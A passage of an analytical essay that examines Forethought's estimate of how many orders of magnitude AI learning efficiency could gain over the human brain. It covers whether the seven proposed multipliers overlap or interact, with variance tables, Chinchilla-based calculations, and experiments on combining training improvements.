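A company could avoid the extra work of teaching AI new techniques by staying with familiar methods, but it would miss better ones. Davidson thinks companies can do that work instead. AI could write its own examples of each new technique, although models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. Developers could also improve sample efficiency directly or extend what models can learn in context. Because the models would be helping with the developers' own research, the developers could see where they struggled and design tests and exercises for those weaknesses. The extra work would no longer be needed once AI can master ideas that no human has written about.

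A commenter on Forethought's essay questioned whether progress could accelerate before AI learns about as efficiently as people. Choosing good experiments takes research taste, and in a fast-moving field researchers have to keep updating it from a few recent results. If AI can't do this, accelerating progress on a fixed supply of computation may be difficult or impossible before then.

Davidson answers a related objection, that some parts of AI research have so little data that AI would already need human-level sample efficiency to automate them. He says that at parity, people would keep doing those parts. Without people, he says, AI could manage with constant checking, testing and long thought, which would slow it down but not enough to lose parity. This answer is reasonable at parity but less convincing afterward, because as AI moves beyond the methods people know, fewer people can help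 and more of the research has little data.

The objection matters most for a modest explosion. If r starts at 1.2, Forethought's median value, and the limits are 11 OOMs away, progress accelerates for only about the first 1.8 OOMs. If the gap to the brain is 4 OOMs, AI still learns less efficiently than a person throughout that acceleration. If AI had to close the gap first, only 7 OOMs would remain when acceleration began, and with the same starting r it would last for about 1.2 OOMs.

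## Double-counting and interaction when the multipliers are combined

The product of the seven ranges on Forethought's list could be wrong even if every range were right. Two improvements may fix the same fault, so the second adds little once the first is in place. Others work well only in combination, so estimates of each one alone are too low. Forethought gives the risk of double counting as one of its two reasons for cutting the top of the range from 14 OOMs to 10, but does not say which entries overlap or by how much.

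### When gains can be multiplied

Suppose a learner needs 100 units of computation to reach some level of skill. Improvement A alone cuts this to 50, improvement B alone cuts it to 25, and the two together cut it to 20. Multiplying the separate gains gives 2 × 4 = 8, but the real gain is 5.

The product is correct if we measure each gain with the earlier ones already in place. If A is added first, it gives a gain of 2, and B then gives 2.5. If B is added first, it gives 4, and A then gives 1.25. The product is 5 either way, but the gain credited to A depends on the order. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes four changes that cut the start-up time of training jobs by 13.2 minutes. The four reductions add up exactly to that total because the engineers measured each one from the step before. The paper notes that such a sum depends on the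 order of the changes and cannot show that they are independent.

Multiplying separately measured gains gives the right total only if they are in the same unit, start from the same baseline, and stay the same size whether or not the other improvements are present. The choice of baseline can determine whether a gain appears to grow over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs, an older type of network, grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

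Each of Forethought's entries starts from an ordinary human life and describes one improvement to it, without the other six. Measuring A and B this way gave 8 instead of 5.

### The spread of the total

Even if the seven gains are entirely separate, their total is as low as the published 4 OOMs only if all seven are at their lowest, and as high as the published 14 OOMs only if all seven are at their highest.

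Suppose each gain is log-uniform, meaning every value within its range is equally likely when written in OOMs. The average is then the middle of the range, and the variance, a measure of spread, is the width squared, divided by 12. When independent gains are combined, their averages and variances add.

| Source of gain | Average (OOMs) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| Data quality | 1.48 | 0.33 |
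| Physical constraints | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| Fundamental improvements | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Relevance, human variation and coordination | 0.74 each | 0.02 each |
| Total | 8.9 | 2.0 |

The variance is 2.0, so the standard deviation is about 1.4 OOMs, and 90% of totals fall between 6.6 and 11.2. The chance of a total below 5 is less than one in a thousand. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the entry for too little data, so estimating that entry more precisely would narrow the range of totals more than doing the same for the other six combined.

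The gains are probably not independent. The closer evolution came to the best possible learning algorithm, the less physical constraints, human variation and fundamental improvements are all likely to be worth. If every pair of gains has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total is about 2.0 + 6.5ρ. A positive correlation therefore widens the range but leaves the average at 8.9.

| Correlation between each pair | 90% range of the total (OOMs) |
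|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 to 11.2 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 to 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 to 12.7 |
| 1 | 4.4 to 13.4 |

Some correlations could also be negative. If two entries are rival explanations for the same weakness in human learning, attributing more of that weakness to one leaves less for the other, which narrows the range.

Forethought's adopted range of 4 to 10 OOMs has a midpoint of 7, so cutting only the top of the range lowers the central estimate by 1.9 OOMs, a factor of about 80. This reduction is in effect Forethought's correction for overlap and implausibility. The change is even larger at the low end. If every total from 4 to 10 is equally likely, 43% are below 6.6, compared with only 5% in the independent calculation. About a quarter of the totals in that calculation are above 10, which the adopted range excludes.

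A correction for overlap should also lower the bottom of the range. If all seven gains were at their lowest values, threefold or tenfold, and two of them were the same improvement, the product would still be three times too high. Leaving the bottom at 4 OOMs makes sense only if the gains never overlap when they are small.

### Entries that describe the same improvement

The multipliers for human variation and fundamental improvements both concern the brain's learning algorithm. The first is an estimate of how much the existing design could improve with the best genes and more changes of the same kind, and the second is an estimate of how much better a different design could be. An AI built on a different design may not benefit from improvements to the old one. In that case, only the larger multiplier applies, and the combined gain is 3 to 30 times instead of 9 to 300.

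The boundary between physical constraints and fundamental improvements is just as unclear. One physical constraint Forethought lists is that a synapse can respond only to what happens near it. A rule that sends errors through the whole network, such as backpropagation, escapes that constraint, but any advantage it has also makes it a better learning algorithm. Removing a constraint helps a learner only if some algorithm uses the added freedom. The two entries would be separate if fundamental improvements included only algorithms that a brain could have run and evolution failed to find, but nothing in the list restricts them in that way.

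Weight sharing, another item under physical constraints, overlaps with the entry for too little data. A network with shared weights gets more examples per connection, so it is less short of data than a brain, even without longer training.

The multipliers for data quality and data quantity overlap when an AI generates its own training data, because the same self-play games can easily be counted under both. Forethought also suggests treating synthetic data as a way to increase effective training compute. An estimate that did this and also multiplied by 300 for data quality would count the gain again.

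The value of better data may also shrink as training gets longer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering out poor text helped at small amounts of computation, but helped less as computation grew, until not filtering was best. Other ways of improving data, such as carefully written demonstrations, might keep their value. Still, a quality gain measured on a short training run cannot simply be multiplied by the gain from a run thousands of times longer.

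Relevance and quality are also hard to separate, since a filter tuned to raise test scores favours text that resembles the test.

We can roughly estimate how large these overlaps could be by assuming that the larger gain in a pair includes all of the smaller one. Each row of the table adds one assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Low end (OOMs) | High end (OOMs) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
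| All seven gains are separate | 3.9 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Fundamental improvements include human variation | 3.4 | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Physical constraints include fundamental improvements | 2.9 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| Data quality includes relevance | 2.4 | 10.5 | 6.5 |

Complete overlap in three places would thus bring the top of the range close to Forethought's 10 OOMs and the bottom down to 2.4, well below 4. Complete overlap is an extreme assumption, since evolution surely missed some improvements for reasons unrelated to physical limits. If each overlap removed half as much, the range would be about 3.1 to 12.2 OOMs, with a midpoint of 7.7.

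### Relevant data and the length of training

Combining two entries can also make the total too low. The calculation for too little data counts all 1e9 seconds of a person's life as useful data points, while the top of the range for relevance assumes that only a tenth of them are useful. Multiplying the two gains therefore mixes inconsistent baselines.

The Chinchilla law gives the saving for one person whose life is only a tenth relevant. With the constants published in 2022:

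1. The brain uses 6 × 1e14 × 1e9 = 6e23 FLOP, as before, because irrelevant experience takes computation too.
2. Only 1e8 data points reduce the loss on the relevant skill. The loss above the irreducible level is 406.4/(1e14)^0.34 + 410.7/(1e8)^0.28 = 0.007 + 2.363 = 2.370. If all 1e9 points were relevant, it would be 1.247.
3. The least computation that reaches a loss of L is about 5.4e19/(L − 1.69)^6.5, a formula that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derives from the same constants. This gives 2.0e17 FLOP for the person with 1e8 relevant points and 1.3e19 for the person with 1e9.
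4. The saving is 6e23 divided by 2.0e17, or about 3 million times, which is 6.5 OOMs.

Adding the two entries gives only 4.7 + 1 = 5.7 OOMs. The difference of 0.8 arises because a person with less relevant experience has learned less, and a small network can match that lower level with very little computation. When lack of data causes nearly all the loss, the minimum computation needed is proportional to D^(1 + β/α), or D^1.82, where D is the amount of relevant data. With a tenth of the data, the network can also be 6.7 times smaller, so the minimum computation falls by a factor of about 66. With the refitted constants, the combined saving is 6.7 OOMs, while adding again gives 5.7.

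Once both calculations describe the same person, the gains multiply properly. For someone with 1e8 relevant data points, correcting the balance between network size and data saves 5.5 OOMs, and removing irrelevant data saves exactly 1 more.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count the gain from relevance twice. An estimate that uses only the 1e8 relevant points but all 6e23 of the brain's FLOP already includes that gain in its 6.5 OOMs. Multiplying by another ten would give 7.5 OOMs, which is 1 OOM too high.

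All of this assumes that the other nine-tenths of life teach nothing useful, which probably understates their value. The discrepancy also appears only when we measure savings downward. It disappears if we measure the gain upward, by asking how much longer a brain of the same size would have to live. That gain was 2.3 OOMs when all experience was relevant. A person with a tenth as much relevant experience per year needs ten times as many years, which adds 1 OOM, for a total of 3.3.

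### Gains in different units

A downward saving and an upward gain can differ even for a single change at a single amount of computation. Epoch AI explains why with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, on which a better method shifts the line to the left. If the new line is parallel to the old one, the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere and the two measures agree, but if the new line is steeper, the distance depends on where we measure it.

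The curves fitted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply, for example, that a modern transformer needs roughly 25 times less computation to match an LSTM trained with 1e18 FLOP, while an LSTM would need roughly 90 times more computation to match a transformer trained with 1e18 FLOP. The change from LSTMs to transformers is therefore worth 1.4 OOMs downward and almost 2 OOMs upward. A product that mixes downward and upward figures has no clear meaning. Forethought's list mixes them, because it includes the downward saving for too little data in a total that Forethought interprets as upward.

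The entry for physical constraints brings in gains from hardware. Forethought's model counts speed separately, so faster signals should add to this entry only if they make better algorithms possible, such as those with many sequential steps. It is hard to know whether the people asked to guess the figure made that distinction.

Coordination is the only one of the seven entries that concerns a team rather than a single learner. Leaving it out lowers the total by 0.5 to 1 OOM. Combined with the three complete overlaps in the table above, this would make the range about 2 to 9.5 OOMs.

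### Experiments that combine improvements

Nobody can test the seven multipliers together, but researchers have tested whether the gains from ordinary improvements to AI training multiply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach's team at MIT took a small modern transformer, reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach a fixed loss. The gains ranged from under 5% for a newer learning-rate schedule to 87% for moving a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady scale. The team then reversed four improvements at once.

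| Changes | Product of separate gains | Gain measured together | Shortfall (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four changes to the transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| All changes since the LSTM | 21.7 | 7.9 | 0.44 |
| Better data and better methods, 2019 to 2025 | 44 | 15 | 0.47 |

The last row comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which combined text datasets and training methods from different years. The three shortfalls are similar, but the first two are hardly independent evidence, because the second comparison includes the four changes from the first. Those four changes account for nearly all of the second comparison's shortfall.

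The shortfall for the four changes is also uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to networks of many sizes. When the team instead compared individual training runs, the combined gain was 2.7, and most of the shortfall disappeared.

The meaning of a shortfall depends on how the researchers measured the separate gains. Suppose two parts help only when used together, so that a network with both needs 25 units of computation and a network with either one or neither needs 100. Removing either part from the complete network quadruples the computation, so each part seems to be worth a factor of 4. The product is 16, although the real gain is 4. Adding either part alone to the network with neither saves no computation, so measuring the gains this way gives a product of 1.

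Gundlach's team measured the effect of removing improvements, and the explanation it suggests is like putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might work even worse there than it did in the original, because the other parts no longer suit it. Forethought's entries instead add one improvement at a time to a human learner. If those improvements depend on each other in the same way, the product of the entries is too low. The experiment is therefore good evidence that separate gains may fail to multiply, but it doesn't show that Forethought's total is too high.

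More recently, in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a language model with about 51 million active parameters. He trained a balanced set of 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each twice with different random starting points. He then compared the average loss of all models with a given change to that of all models without it, so he did not have to choose between adding changes and removing them.

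A mixture-of-experts design lowered the loss by 0.098, a newer optimiser called Muon by 0.051, a different memory mechanism in most layers by 0.037, and extra normalisation by 0.019. These gains mostly added up, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16. But some changes clearly affected one another. Muon lowered the loss by 0.063 without the new memory mechanism and by only 0.038 with it, while extra normalisation lowered it by 0.008 without the mixture of experts and by 0.031 with it. These estimates ignore interactions among three or more changes, which the design can't separate from those between pairs.

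The fifth change, a gate on the output of the attention layers, is an example of double counting. It lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model but made no difference on average over the 16 combinations, so something else among the changes probably supplied the same benefit. An estimate based on separate tests would have included the gate's gain, even though a developer who adopted all five changes might not get it. The mixture-of-experts models also had about three times as many parameters in total, so part of the largest gain comes from greater size.

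Sengupta measured loss, and when the reductions in loss from two changes add, their savings in computation don't multiply. By the Chinchilla formula with the published constants, the computation needed is proportional to the reducible loss (the loss above the irreducible level) raised to the power of −6.5. Suppose the reducible loss is 1.0 and two changes each lower it by 0.3. Each change alone is worth about 10 times as much computation. Together they lower the reducible loss to 0.4, which is worth 386 times as much computation, almost four times the product of 103. Multiplying the separate gains would therefore undercount the combined gain, even though the changes don't interact in their effect on loss. The same problem arises with test scores, which is how *Pretraining progress is mostly data* could find that data and methods had nearly additive effects on scores while their combined savings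 in computation were well below the product of their separate savings.

Apparent interactions can also be accidents of the experiment. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) tested whether removing part of a network's attention mechanism changed the benefit of a particular data treatment. The first estimate of the interaction was large, at −0.69. But the two networks had started with different weights in 53 of their 140 shared components, despite using the same random seed. After the researchers copied the starting weights across, the estimate was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

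Diminishing gains over time are weaker evidence of overlap. *Parameter Golf* (2026) describes a contest held that year to build small language models, in which entrants improved the main measure by 0.10 in the first five days and by about 0.06 in the next 30. Much of the early progress came from fixing evaluation errors and wasted bytes, which entrants could do only once, though later changes also had to improve on an already strong model.

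Some larger improvements also depend on each other. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because better data had made the models good enough to succeed at some tasks by chance. Testing reinforcement learning on an older model would have shown almost no benefit.

In these experiments, some gains overlap, some reinforce each other and some simply add up. The networks are small, and the gains total at most about 1.6 OOMs. If Forethought's central total of 8.9 OOMs shrank by about 29%, as the combination of data and methods did, it would fall to 6.4. This is close to the adopted midpoint of 7, but there is no good reason to expect the same share to be lost for changes that are millions of times larger.

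### Comparison with past progress

Past progress provides a check that doesn't require multiplying separate gains, because a measured total already includes every overlap and interaction. Forethought compares its estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs with the 2 OOMs gained in three years at GPT-2's level of performance. Its estimate is two to five times as large in OOMs.

More recent estimates are higher. In the median of MIRI's estimates, the computation needed for a given capability falls 16-fold per year, which would amount to 3.6 OOMs over three years. A reader of the longer version of MIRI's analysis thought this rate was reasonable for benchmark scores but too high for how fast the underlying algorithms catch up. For pretraining alone, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a gain of 3,360 times, or 3.5 OOMs, between 2012 and 2023. Changing the assumed difference in slope between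 LSTMs and transformers by a quarter in either direction gives estimates from 485 to about 36,000 times.

Lukas Finnveden objected that the GPT-2 comparison measures downward gains, while Forethought's headroom consists of upward ones. To address this, Tom Davidson proposed testing how good a model can be trained today on an old training budget.

A comparison by Epoch AI comes close to this. gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Epoch AI calculates that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, based on how scores on that test rose with computation in earlier GPT models. Over five years, that is an improvement of 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs for the same amount of training computation. At the same pace, an improvement of 4 to 10 OOMs would take between 6 and 33 years.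 The comparison involves one pair of models and one test, and leaves out the computation used by any larger model that helped produce the newer model's training data.

A software intelligence explosion would also lack the growth in training computation that made some past improvements valuable. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms put the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold (4.3 OOMs) with the actual growth in computation, but at only 155-fold (2.2 OOMs) if computation had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers.

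According to the notes, this could raise or lower expectations for the future. Progress at fixed computation has been slower than the usual estimates suggest, which is a reason to expect less. But each increase in computation may make new kinds of improvement possible, so a software intelligence explosion that began with training runs far larger than today's might yield many improvements that researchers have not yet been able to try.

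Finnveden also questioned whether a very large gain is implausible in itself, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson thought this was a great example but noted that early transistors were far worse than what evolution had produced, whereas the seven multipliers measure gains starting from the level evolution had reached.
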